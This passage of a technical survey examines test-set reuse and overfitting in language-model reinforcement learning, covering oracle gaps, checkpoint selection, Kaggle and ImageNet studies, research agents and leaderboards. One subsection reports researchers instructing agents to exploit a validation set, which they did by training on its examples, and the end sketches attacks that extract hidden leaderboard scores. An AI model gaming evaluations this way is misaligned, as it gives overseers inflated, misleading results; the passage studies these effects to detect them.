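Zuo and colleagues also trained the 7B model on MATH-500 with the real answer key. The learning curve was close to TTRL's, so having the answers made surprisingly little difference. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied clipping, asked how much it helps to train on the test set, answers included, instead of the training set.

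They call a model trained on the test set an oracle. If $P_{\text{test}}$ is the oracle's accuracy on the test set and $P_{\text{train}}$ the accuracy there of a model trained on the training set, the oracle performance gap is

$$\text{OPG}=\frac{P_{\text{test}}-P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

They measured it in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for both GRPO and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce written solutions. GSM8K contains school word problems, and HeadQA contains questions from Spanish medical exams.

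| Benchmark | Model | Untrained | RL on training set | RL on test set | OPG, RL (%) | OPG, SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.2 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 0.0 | 22.5 |
| MATH | 7B | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.1 | 34.6 |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.2 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 3B | 33.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 | −0.8 | 16.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 7B | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.7 | 36.0 |
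| HeadQA | 3B | 55.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 0.5 | 25.0 |
| HeadQA | 7B | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.5 | 32.0 |

The gap for reinforcement learning is tiny, but probably not zero. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with another algorithm, a Llama model, three other subjects and different settings for the drift penalty and temperature. The oracle scored higher in all 20 comparisons, by at most 1.2 points. Dividing the gap by the whole score also understates it. On GSM8K, the 3B oracle gained 5.0 points over the untrained model and the ordinary model gained 4.0, so a fifth of the oracle's gain depended on seeing the test set.

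The contrast with SFT is less reliable than the table suggests, because SFT mostly made the models worse. The 7B model scored 68.8% on MATH before training, 42.0% after SFT on the training set and 64.2% after SFT on the test set, so both SFT models being compared did worse than the untrained one. The SFT oracles' HeadQA scores also match the untrained models' to two decimals, which looks like a copying error.

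*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data raised scores by 11.3 points, and including the benchmark questions added another 8.8 on average. Including them in reinforcement learning made no significant difference after a short period of training.

### Stress tests

Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks can no longer tell real generalization from fitting, and they back this up with three harder tests.

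They first trained a separate model on each of five difficulty levels. The 7B models had similar averages, from 78.6% to 80.1%, but on the hardest level the model trained on those problems scored 64.0%, while the others scored 52.0% to 57.0%. It may have memorized the problems or just become better at problems of that difficulty. On new problems of the hardest level, the same kind of training raised the 7B model's score by only 2.5 points, which suggests memorization. But it raised the 3B model's score by 25 points on the new problems and by only three on the problems it had trained on. The new set appears to have only 40 problems per level, and the researchers chose checkpoints by their score on it, so neither model's gain on the new problems deserves much weight.

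Next, they trained on 2,000 closely related problems and tested on five sets of 80, ordered by how much their wording and content differed from the training problems. The 7B model gained 7.3 points on the nearest set and lost 2.5 on the farthest. A steady decline with distance is plausible, but the 2.5-point loss is only two problems and could be chance.

The last test changes a rule in a question. One example defines average speed as time divided by distance, but the model ignores this and answers 60 km/h, which is correct only under the usual definition. The trained 7B model scored 74.8% on ordinary questions and 41.2% on altered ones. Chen and colleagues don't give the untrained model's score on the altered questions, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning caused the drop.

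### Why the gap is so small

Chen and colleagues think the training and test sets are too similar for the test to reveal overfitting. They found, for instance, that the 7B model scored 73.6% after training on a tenth of the MATH training set, almost as high as after training on the whole set. An alternative explanation is that the model learns so little about individual problems during reinforcement learning that there is hardly any overfitting to reveal.

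The 7B oracle got 26% of the MATH test questions wrong even after training on them with the right answers, which suggests that it had not memorised those answers. Similarity between the training and test sets can explain why both were equally useful for learning general habits. But however similar the sets were, a model that had memorised the test answers would have scored close to 100%, and the gap would have been large.

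The oracle also had little chance to memorise during training. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per question and made five passes, so each question supplied at most 25 right-or-wrong signals. If the model solves a question 2% of the time, there is a 60% chance that all 25 answers are wrong, in which case the model learns nothing from that question. In SFT, by contrast, the model sees the solution on every pass.

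The result can change with more passes. In one-example training, the model learned to solve its single problem almost every time within 100 steps, after about 100,000 attempts. After TTRL's 5,120 answers per AIME question, the 4B model's answer to every question had become fixed. A gap near zero after 25 answers per question is therefore little reassurance about training on a few problems, where a leaked test question could come up thousands of times. The leak would also be hard to detect afterwards, because reinforcement learning can make a model's answers uniform even on questions it never trained on, as *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

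## Choosing checkpoints and settings by test score

Most researchers keep the test questions out of training and use the test scores only to choose, for example, which checkpoint to report or which learning rate to use. To measure how much choosing by test score adds to a score, researchers can train a pool of models, select one by its test score and another by its score on a separate validation set, and compare the two on the test set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert did this with 36,000 models in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026).

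### Two picks from the same pool

They trained image and text classifiers, which are much smaller than the language models discussed so far, on five benchmarks, with eight architectures per benchmark. They made 30 runs per architecture. In each run they trained 30 models, each with a randomly drawn configuration of learning rate, random seed and a few other settings.

If $A(\lambda, D)$ is the accuracy on dataset $D$ of the model trained with configuration $\lambda$, the *adaptive overfitting gap* is

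$$\Delta = A(\lambda_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{test}}) - A(\lambda_{\text{val}}, D_{\text{test}})$$

where $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ is the configuration with the highest test score and $\lambda_{\text{val}}$ the one with the highest validation score. If the test set picks a model that scores 87% on it, and the validation set picks one that scores 86% on the test set, the gap is one point. The gap can't be negative, because $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ has the best test score in the pool by definition.

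Despite its name, the gap measures selection bias, not adaptive overfitting in the strict sense. All 30 configurations are random draws, so none depends on an earlier score. The validation and test sets are random halves of the same leftover data, so selecting on either gives equally good models on average, and the mean gap is how much luck raises the winning test score. Results on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 photographs, support this. Models picked by validation score averaged 86.16%, and those picked by test score averaged 86.12%.

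The table shows the gap averaged over the eight architectures. The fourth column is that average gap divided by the standard error of a single score at that benchmark's average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Mean gap (points) | Gap in standard errors | Runs with no gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 48 |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 20 |
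| MRPC (paraphrase or not) | 750 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 13 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 41 |
| RTE (does one text imply another) | 509 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 26 |

The gap became statistically significant after about 13 configurations on CIFAR-10 and about three on the other benchmarks. Fregonara and colleagues count a positive gap as a win for test-set tuning and a zero gap as half a win, and they call the result significant if the 95% interval for the win rate stays above one half. This test is easy to pass because the gap can never be negative, so four positive gaps in 30 runs are enough. A significant result shows only that the two rules sometimes pick different models.

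In most runs with no gap, both rules picked the same configuration. When one configuration is clearly better than the other 29, it scores highest on both halves of the data, so access to the test set gives no advantage.

The mean gap was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation in 20 of 24 cases on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and MRPC, and in 15 of 16 cases on the other two benchmarks. The paper treats this as a sign that the damage is mild. But averaging over more runs reduces run-to-run variation because it can push a score either way. Averaging doesn't reduce the gap, which always pushes the score up.

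Tuning on the test set instead of the validation set barely changed the ranking of the eight architectures, and never changed which one came first. The order was identical on three benchmarks. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of neighbours swapped places, but the scores in each pair were too close to tell apart. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they say so. However, their rankings use averages over 30 runs with fresh data splits, while many reinforcement-learning papers have one run per method.

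### From 500 test examples to 30

The smallest test set in this experiment is 17 times the size of an AIME exam. The CIFAR-10.1 check uses the same pools of models, so it gives some idea of what happens on a smaller test set. Models chosen by their CIFAR-10.1 score scored about 0.4 points higher on it than models chosen by the other rules. This gap was more than three times as large as the gap on the larger test set, and CIFAR-10.1 is less than a fifth the size of that set, but both gaps were about half a standard error.

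If the gap also stays between half and one standard error on a 30-problem exam with one answer per problem, picking the best of 30 settings would add four to eight points to a score near 30%. This is a long extrapolation, and the two kinds of experiment differ in several ways that affect it.

A classifier gives the same answer every time, so the gaps in the table come entirely from the choice of test examples. A language model's score also has decoding noise.

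The two rules are also likely to make identical picks less often on a small exam. They agreed least often on the text tasks, where test sets were mostly small and training was noisy. Fregonara and colleagues repeated one MNIST-1D experiment with 100 configurations to test whether a larger search would matter. The two rules still tied in 53% of runs, compared with 57% before. But the new experiment also used larger validation and test sets, with 10,000 examples each, which makes the rules agree more often and could have hidden the effect of the larger search.

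In reinforcement learning, researchers choose a checkpoint within each run as well as a configuration. Scores can vary widely within a run, as they did in the random-reward experiments by Mao and colleagues. But the scores of neighbouring checkpoints share much of the same random error, so the four-to-eight-point estimate applies better to choosing a learning rate than to choosing a checkpoint.

Random search is also a mild form of tuning, and the experiment doesn't measure how much larger the gap would be if a researcher looked at each score before choosing the next setting. It doesn't cover many groups reusing the same benchmark for years, either.

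### Three checkpoint rules

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), by a team from Salesforce and the University of Minnesota, provides direct evidence from reinforcement learning. In the training method it studies, the model writes a solution, and the software then samples new endings from a point in the middle. If the new endings succeed more or less often than the original, the step at that point probably mattered. The team proposes *belief-shift branching*, which starts the new endings just before the step where the model's expected final answer changes most.

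They compared two versions of this method with two baselines, one that forks at the midpoint and one that forks where the model is least certain of its wording. They ran all four on three models and two subjects, mathematics and programming, for a total of 24 training runs. They tested each run every 20 steps on the same benchmarks that they report. The mathematics benchmarks were OlympiadBench, AIME 2026 and 500 problems from Omni-MATH.

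The team then recomputed all 24 results under three rules:

1. **Best aggregate.** Report the single checkpoint with the highest average over the benchmarks. The paper's main results use this rule, as do the headline scores for one-example training.
2. **Separate bests.** Report each benchmark's highest score in the run, even if the scores come from different checkpoints.
3. **Fixed budget.** Report the checkpoint at the same step for every method in a comparison.

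Averages from separate bests were 0.52 points higher than those from the best-aggregate rule. They were also higher than the fixed-budget averages, by 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the belief-shift methods. Subtracting 0.52 from these gains suggests that the best-aggregate rule beat the fixed budget by roughly 1.2 to 1.5 points. However, the paper's wording is ambiguous, and the 1.98 and 1.71 figures may instead be the best-aggregate rule's gains over the fixed budget.

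Luck could account for most of this. In the mathematics runs on OLMo-3-7B, decoding noise in the three-benchmark average has a standard deviation of at most about one point. If a run's last ten evaluations came from equally good checkpoints, the best would score up to 1.5 points above their mean.

Some of the advantage may still be real, since a run can get worse before it reaches the fixed step. Testing the chosen checkpoints on new problems would show how much of it is real, but this is impossible for two of the three models in mathematics. The team ran those experiments with checkpoint saving switched off and took the scores from the logs, so the model weights that produced the best scores no longer exist.

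### Why equal treatment protects a comparison

Write $\mu$ for a method's true accuracy and $b$ for the average amount that selection adds to its score. When a paper compares methods A and B, the reported difference is on average

$$(\mu_A + b_A) - (\mu_B + b_B) = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

If researchers choose checkpoints and settings the same way for both methods, $b_A$ and $b_B$ are similar and mostly cancel in the difference between their scores. An absolute score includes all of $b$. So does a gain over an untrained model, because researchers usually test the untrained model once but pick the trained one from many checkpoints.

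In the belief-shift experiments, picking the best results separately raised scores by nearly two points over the fixed budget, but it helped the baselines only 0.27 points more than the new methods. Because that difference favored the baselines, the selection rule can't have created the new methods' advantage. One of the new methods had the best mathematics average on all three models under every rule.

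Smaller differences were less stable. Under best aggregate, one belief-shift method led the other by 1.1 points on OLMo mathematics, 23.3% to 22.2%, but both scored 21.2% under the fixed budget. In programming with Qwen3-4B, all four methods were within 0.8 points of each other, and a baseline took the lead under the fixed budget. Treating all methods equally removes bias only on average, and chance still affects each method's score.

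#### Unequal tuning

The cancellation fails when one method is tried more times than the other. If researchers tested 20 equally good variants of their own method on a 30-problem exam, with eight answers per problem, and ran the baseline once, the best variant would score about 5.5 points above the variants' average by chance. That whole excess would count as an advantage over the baseline.

A longer run has a similar effect. In the OLMo programming experiment, one belief-shift method reached 34.9% at step 520, while the next-best method peaked at 31.5%. When the team cut all four runs off at step 440, the leading method's best score was 33.1% and its lead fell from 3.4 points to 1.6. The extra 80 steps may have brought real improvement, four more chances at a lucky score, or both.

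Picking the highest-scoring checkpoint also helps a method more if its scores are more erratic, even when every method has the same number of checkpoints. If chance variation has a standard deviation of two points for one method and one point for another, picking the best of 20 checkpoints adds about 3.7 points to the first method's score and 1.9 to the second's.

New methods tend to have more settings to tune than their baselines. The belief-shift team later found that letting the model write four tokens of its expected answer instead of one raised the OLMo mathematics average from 23.3% to 26.8%. Reporting the higher score would have almost doubled the lead over midpoint forking, which has no equivalent setting, from 3.8 points to 7.3. The team kept 23.3% in the main results, so this choice didn't inflate the comparison.

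On three of the five benchmarks in the classifier experiment, the second-best architecture would have ranked first if its developers had tuned it on the test set while the leader's developers used a validation set.

A validation set removes only part of this problem. It prevents luck on the test set from deciding which checkpoint or settings are chosen, but a method tried with 20 learning rates will often outperform one tried with a single learning rate. The difference will also appear on a new test set, but it comes from the extra tuning rather than the paper's proposed method.

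### Choosing without the test set

The simplest remedy is to set aside some training problems. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AIPO*, trained models that could consult helper models during training but had to work alone in the final test. They held out part of the training data, scored each run on it every ten steps, and reported the checkpoint with the highest validation score. They used the same held-out problems and schedule for their own method and every reinforcement-learning baseline.

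Scores in these runs were essentially flat after 100 to 120 steps, and training continued to step 200. Picking one of the last nine checkpoints by its AIME 2024 score would therefore have raised the reported score mostly through luck, by up to about three points even with 16 answers per problem. AIPO led ordinary GRPO by 3.2 points on that exam when the helpers were no larger than the model in training. Picking AIPO's checkpoint by test score, but not GRPO's, could alone have produced a lead of this size.

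Researchers who pick every checkpoint on held-out problems can still overfit to the AIME if they use its scores to choose the learning rate. They need to choose their other settings on held-out problems too.

#### A development set from a reported benchmark

Overlap between the two sets weakens the protection. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write questions from textbooks and another to answer them. The question writer earned a reward when training on its question would push the answering model in a direction that should improve its answers to 800 development questions. These came from SuperGPQA, a large collection of graduate-level questions that the paper also uses as a test.

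The 800 development questions had more influence than validation questions normally do, even though the answering model never trained on them and the question writer never saw them in its prompt. INFUSER used them to compute a direction for improvement in each of its 100 iterations, whereas a rule for choosing checkpoints uses a few dozen scores.

The 800 questions make up 3% of SuperGPQA, so direct overlap could explain only about two points of the 4B model's 7.6-point gain (from 25.9% to 33.5%), even if the model answered all of them correctly. Chen and colleagues report that little leaked through the development set and still treat SuperGPQA as a valid test.

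The comparison with other methods is more doubtful, because only INFUSER steered its training towards the style and subjects of SuperGPQA. With the 4B model, it beat the best competitor on SuperGPQA by 3.3 points. On GPQA-Diamond, a separate set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 36.8%, while two competitors reported over 39%. With the 8B model, it came second on GPQA-Diamond, one point behind.

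#### Using the training log

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, tried to do without a validation set. Their method needs only the answers and rewards that training has already produced:

1. Take the problems from the 100 steps before a checkpoint. With eight problems per step, that makes 800.
2. Rank them by the model's uncertainty, measured as the average negative log-probability per token of its answers.
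3. Keep the most uncertain few percent. At 3%, this leaves 24 problems.
4. Score the checkpoint by the average reward on these problems.

The idea is that success on problems that are hard for the model indicates general ability better than success on easy ones. The experiments used three models of up to a billion parameters and three training sets, with three training seeds each and ten checkpoints per run. Pairing each model with each of four benchmarks gives 12 cases per training set.

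Their method gave the best result in six, nine and five of the 12 cases. Validation reward, the usual standard, did poorly. When the models trained on GSM8K's school problems, it gave the best result in four cases and tied for second place. When they trained on DeepScaleR's competition problems, it gave the best result in none.

This is weaker evidence against validation sets than it looks. If all five rules were equally good, a given rule would still win none of the 12 cases about 7% of the time. The cases also aren't independent, because all four benchmarks test the same chosen checkpoints. Validation did better with GSM8K, even though the test problems are much harder than GSM8K's. This suggests that a mismatch between validation and test problems didn't cause its failure.

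Counting wins also hides the size of the differences. This table averages the scores over all nine combinations of model and training set.

| How the checkpoint was chosen | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 38.3 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 19.6 |
| Validation reward | 38.2 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 19.8 |
| Reward on the highest-reward problems | 38.1 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 20.1 |
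| Reward on the most uncertain problems | 39.1 | 6.7 | 10.5 | 23.1 |
| Last checkpoint, no selection | 37.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 20.4 |

The rules differ by at most 1.5 points on every exam except the AMC, which is the smallest. On the AMC, the new method leads validation reward by 3.3 points, a little more than two standard errors of decoding noise, which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

Nguyen and colleagues also used test scores to tune their new method. For each model and training set, they chose the percentage of problems to keep that gave the highest accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four benchmarks they reported. Their lead of about one point on MATH-500 is therefore partly a result of evaluation reuse, although they did not use the other three benchmarks directly in that choice.

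A validation set can help find a good checkpoint and keep the test score unbiased. These results concern only the first purpose. As long as the validation problems are separate from the test problems, the test score is an unbiased estimate of the chosen checkpoint's accuracy, even if that checkpoint is a poor one. Committing in advance to the last checkpoint also keeps the score unbiased, and it requires no validation problems. In these experiments, the last checkpoint did about as well as those chosen by validation, averaging 18.7% over the four benchmarks compared with 18.5%.

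## Reuse by research agents and on leaderboards with several benchmarks

A validation set also becomes unreliable if researchers tune on it for long enough. For most of the 2010s, thousands of researchers used a few public test sets as a shared validation set. Two large studies found that this caused little overfitting, although worst-case theory suggests it should have made the test sets unreliable.

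### New photographs for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for the image-recognition benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original photograph sources and labelling instructions. Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

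If $a$ stands for accuracy, $S$ and $S'$ for the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ for the kinds of image they came from, the drop has three parts:

$$a_S-a_{S'}=\underbrace{(a_S-a_D)}_{\text{adaptive overfitting}}+\underbrace{(a_D-a_{D'})}_{\text{different images}}+\underbrace{(a_{D'}-a_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

The new sets are large enough to rule out chance, but a single model's drop can't separate overfitting from a change in the images. Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models. If researchers had been fitting the old test sets, the later models would have gained on the old images without gaining much on the new ones. In fact the ranking of the models barely changed, and on CIFAR-10 the scores followed the line

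$$\text{new}=1.69\times\text{old}-72.7$$

A rise from 90% to 95% on the old images thus corresponds to a rise from 79.4% to 87.9% on the new ones. The slope for ImageNet was 1.11.

A slope above one partly reflects the ceiling at 100%. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% on the original test set to 95.5% on the new one, and an older method based on random features fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. A probit scale, which converts percentages to positions on a bell curve, stretches differences near the ceiling, and on that scale the two models are 1.08 units apart on both test sets. Progress therefore carried over in full but didn't grow, which is still strong evidence against overfitting.

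The drop in accuracy probably came from small differences in how people selected the images. When Recht and colleagues kept only the ImageNet photographs that labellers most often matched to their category, average accuracy rose two points above the original level. Their design can't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same number of points.

LIMR, the model trained on 1,389 selected problems, gained ten points on AIME 2024 and nothing on AIME 2025. Recht and colleagues looked for this pattern, in which gains on an older test don't carry over to a newer one, but didn't find it.

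### Kaggle contests

Kaggle contests avoid the problem of different images because the platform usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants see their public scores during the contest, and the private scores decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

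The average gap was within two points in most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, and it went in either direction about equally often. In the four busiest contests, the largest of which had 35,247 submissions, even the top tenth of submissions showed gaps of about a point or less. In the photo-quality contest that Blum and Hardt used to test the Ladder, the leading entries tended to do slightly better on the private part.

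A stricter test found more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. However, it assumed an independent split for every submission, and with 200,000 test examples even a negligible gap is statistically significant. Some overfitting probably occurred, but it was too small to matter.

Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps. One had a split that wasn't random, and another drew its data from only seven people. In the other three, the public or private part had 90, 100 or 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers and suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

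The contests with tiny test sets most resemble a maths exam, but they provide little evidence for or against overfitting. With 90 examples, an unlucky split can move every submission's score in the same direction even if nobody has overfitted. The study is therefore reassuring about test sets of thousands of examples but provides almost no evidence about sets of 30.

### Why the test sets lasted

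One explanation is that researchers mostly submit similar models. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong on the same image. The pairs agreed in this sense on 85% of images, while models with the same accuracies and independent mistakes would agree on 62%. Chance tends to raise or lower the scores of similar models together, so trying another one gives less opportunity to find a lucky score. With ImageNet's 50,000 images, the ordinary union bound guarantees scores accurate to within one percentage point for up to about 257,000 models fixed in advance. Accounting for similarity allows about four times as many.

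This protects language models less, because they sample their answers. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem, two runs will give the same result, right or wrong, on only 58% of problems on average.

Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers behave like the Ladder and respond only to results that clearly beat the previous best. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour either explanation.

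Arora and Zhang propose another in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). They imagine an expert who knows the field but has been asleep since before the benchmark appeared, and ask how long a description this expert would need to rebuild the model. A description of $b$ bits can specify at most $2^b$ models, so the union bound has to cover only that many, however many experiments led to the description. One version of their count assigns ten bits to each English word. A 100-word description then gives a 95% margin of about eight points on a test set of 50,000 images. On a 30-problem exam, a single word chosen with the help of the test scores gives a margin of 42 points.

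### Agents that search for hundreds of rounds

AI research agents can query a validation set far more often than a person would. In earlier work on agents competing in old Kaggle contests, choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. That comparison overstates the damage from overfitting to the validation set, because choosing by test score also favors submissions that scored well on the test set by chance, as in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*.

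In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) made their agents' scores more reliable. They split the labelled data once, using 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final model. Because the split was fixed and a separate program did the scoring, agents could not benefit from a lucky new split or report their own results. The agents' average percentile rank on the contest leaderboards rose from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72. They conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorised data, had caused the apparent overfitting in earlier work. Noise can still inflate a score, though, if an agent keeps the candidate with the luckiest split.

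#### Rebuilding a result from 32 tokens

Bertran, Roth and Wu tested the short-description explanation experimentally in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. An *explorer* agent repeatedly edits a training program, trains a model and sees the model's validation score, for up to several hundred rounds. Each time the explorer beats its best score, a *compressor* agent reads the explorer's log and writes a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens. A *reproducer* agent then trains a new model from the prompt and the training data. The reproducer never sees the validation set or the explorer's code, and its instructions forbid trying several seeds or settings.

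Any information the reproducer has about the validation set must have come through the prompt. If its model does as well as the explorer's, the explorer's success can't have depended on thousands of chance features of the validation set, because they wouldn't fit in the prompt.

The eight tasks ranged from predicting incomes to training a small language model. With 32 tokens, the reproducer's score came within 5% of the explorer's at 38 of 41 records. The language-model recipe still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but failed at eight, where the prompt omitted details such as the batch size.

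A 5% tolerance is generous. On SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, reproducers with a blank prompt averaged 91.1%, while the best model in a related run scored 94.3%. These scores are within 5% of each other, so the criterion can hardly show that the prompt mattered on this task. On the gene-expression task, the blank prompt gave 61.8% against about 75%, so the prompt clearly carried useful information.

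More direct evidence comes from separate holdout sets that the explorers never saw. Validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight tasks. The smallest validation set had 5,000 examples, so this result is also weak evidence about very small sets.

#### One bit per submission

In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues restricted what the explorer could learn:

1. The explorer submits a model.
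2. A program scores it on the validation set and keeps the score secret.
3. The program replies "improved" if the model beats the best so far, and "not improved" otherwise.
4. The run stops after 50 submissions or seven improvements.

Unlike the original Ladder, this version never publishes a score and has no minimum step. Its guarantee comes from counting the possible histories. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the history up to the $j$-th improvement depends only on when the other $j-1$ occurred. With at most $T$ submissions, there are at most

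$$N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

possibilities, and the union bound gives a margin of

$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta_j$ is the permitted chance of failure at that improvement. Dividing a total of 5% equally among the seven improvements gives these margins, in points:

| Improvement | Possible histories | 5,000 examples | 500 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 31 |
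| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 | 9.8 | 40 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 | 12.4 | 51 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 61 |

Allowing for fourteen million possible histories only doubles the margin. The guarantee is still useful at the seventh improvement with 5,000 examples, but with 30 problems it is too wide to be useful even at the first.

Bertran and colleagues also give a tighter formula for right-or-wrong scores, which roughly halves the margin when accuracy is near 94% but helps less when accuracy is closer to 50%. For a model that solves nine of 30 problems, the formula bounds the true accuracy between 9% and 60% at the first improvement, and between 1% and 84% at the seventh. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in the original Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when samples are small.

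The explorers that received one bit instead of a score matched or slightly beat the ordinary explorers on the holdout sets in all eight tasks. This suggests that they mostly needed to tell good ideas from bad ones and didn't need exact scores. An exam of 30 questions is often too small even for that, since a real improvement of five points can appear as a loss.

#### Agents told to exploit the validation set

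To check that their test could detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues told explorers to maximise validation accuracy by any means and gave them the validation examples themselves. On some tasks, the researchers also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels.

The agents soon began training on the validation examples. For 38 of the 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers with prompts of up to 128 tokens failed to match the explorer in all 38 of these cases, and in six of the other 64. The false advantage disappeared because a short prompt can't contain hundreds of validation examples.

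This tests for blatant cheating, which is closer to training on the test set than to choosing a learning rate that happened to score well. A score inflated by two points would go unnoticed under the same 5% tolerance.

### Does a one-example recipe fit into a prompt?

Most of a recipe for training on a few problems can be described briefly by giving the name of the starting model, GRPO, a learning rate and a number of steps. Specifying the chosen problem adds little to this description, even though the problem's text might take 100 tokens, because the amount of information depends on the number of alternatives. Picking one of 1,209 numbered problems takes about ten bits, less than a single token can carry.

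Wang and colleagues trained on 14 problems one at a time, with up to 100 checkpoints each. Treating these as 1,400 models fixed in advance gives a margin of about 10.5 points on MATH-500 and 43 on an AIME. The reported 37.6-point rise on MATH-500 is well outside that margin, but the gap of a point or two between training on one problem and training on 1,209 is well within it. The count of 1,400 excludes the other settings they tuned on the benchmarks, so the proper margins are somewhat wider.

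Someone reproducing the result would need to know which problem to use, because the best of the 14 problems gave 74.4% on MATH-500 and the median was 67.1%. If told only to "train on one competition problem", they would typically score about seven points below the best. Most of that gap would reflect real differences between the problems, not overfitting, because the standard error is only two points.

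A lucky training seed is harder to pass on. In the random-reward experiments by Mao and colleagues, one run in 16 reached 80%, while the median was 11.5%. Four bits are enough to identify the winning seed, but rounding differences between graphics processors could make a second run with that seed train differently. With a new seed, the reproducer would probably end up far below 80%, and the compression test would flag the result. It would be correct to reject the *recipe* on that basis, but the failure would not be evidence of an inflated score, because the 80% model really was good at those problems.

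Leaked questions can cause the opposite error. An instruction to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-toss rewards fits easily into 32 tokens, and a reproducer would often get the large gain on MATH-500. If part of that gain comes from memorised answers, those answers reach the new model through its starting parameters, not through the prompt. The mathematical guarantee then fails, because it assumes that the prompt is the model's only source of information about the test. Bertran and colleagues recognise this danger, and on ImageNet they made the agents train from scratch. Reinforcement learning on a few problems can't start from scratch, because it depends on what the starting model has already learned.

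### Many ways to be best

Each task in Bertran and colleagues' experiments had one score, but many leaderboards for language models report several, and users care about different ones. Allouah and Duchi show that this weakens the protection against overfitting that comes from responding only when a model sets a record, because a model that sets no record on the average may still be best on another measure.

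In their two-criteria example, the criteria could be the percentages of wrong answers in algebra and geometry, with the models arriving in alphabetical order.

| Model | Algebra errors | Geometry errors | Equal weights | Geometry only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| B | 40 | 40 | **40** | 40 |
| C | 90 | 10 | 50 | **10** |

With equal weights, B beats A by ten points and C sets no record, so a leaderboard that tracks only this average would reveal nothing new about C. But C leads by 30 points on geometry, so a leaderboard that serves a user who cares only about geometry must reveal C's score.

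Allouah and Duchi call the longest possible sequence of such leaders the *frontier capacity*. If $b_t$ lists the error rates of model $t$, the model counts when some permitted set of weights $w_t$ puts it ahead of every earlier model by at least a margin $\gamma$:

$$\langle w_t,\ b_s-b_t\rangle\ \ge\ \gamma\qquad\text{for every } s<t$$

The brackets mean a weighted sum over the criteria. With a margin of ten points, a single criterion allows at most 11 leaders as the error rate falls from 100% to zero. Six criteria that users consult one at a time allow 61. If users can mix the criteria in any proportions, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. For six criteria, a general upper limit is $11^6$, about 1.8 million, though the true capacity could be far smaller.

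Whenever a model becomes the best under some weighting of the benchmarks, the leaderboard publishes its score, which includes any luck the model had on these particular questions. An attacker can use these scores to collect lucky models and combine them, as in Blum and Hardt's majority-vote attack.

Allouah and Duchi prove that, with a fixed number of criteria, the test set must grow like $\log k$ in the worst case to keep the best scores accurate over $k$ submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a sufficiently large multiple of $\log k$, the test set must grow like $\sqrt{k}$, the same rate as when a benchmark must score every submission accurately.

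An attacker can still work out a model's score when a leaderboard hides the scores and names only the leader. The attacker submits the model alongside one with a known score and sees which wins. Repeating this with different known scores gradually reveals the unknown one.

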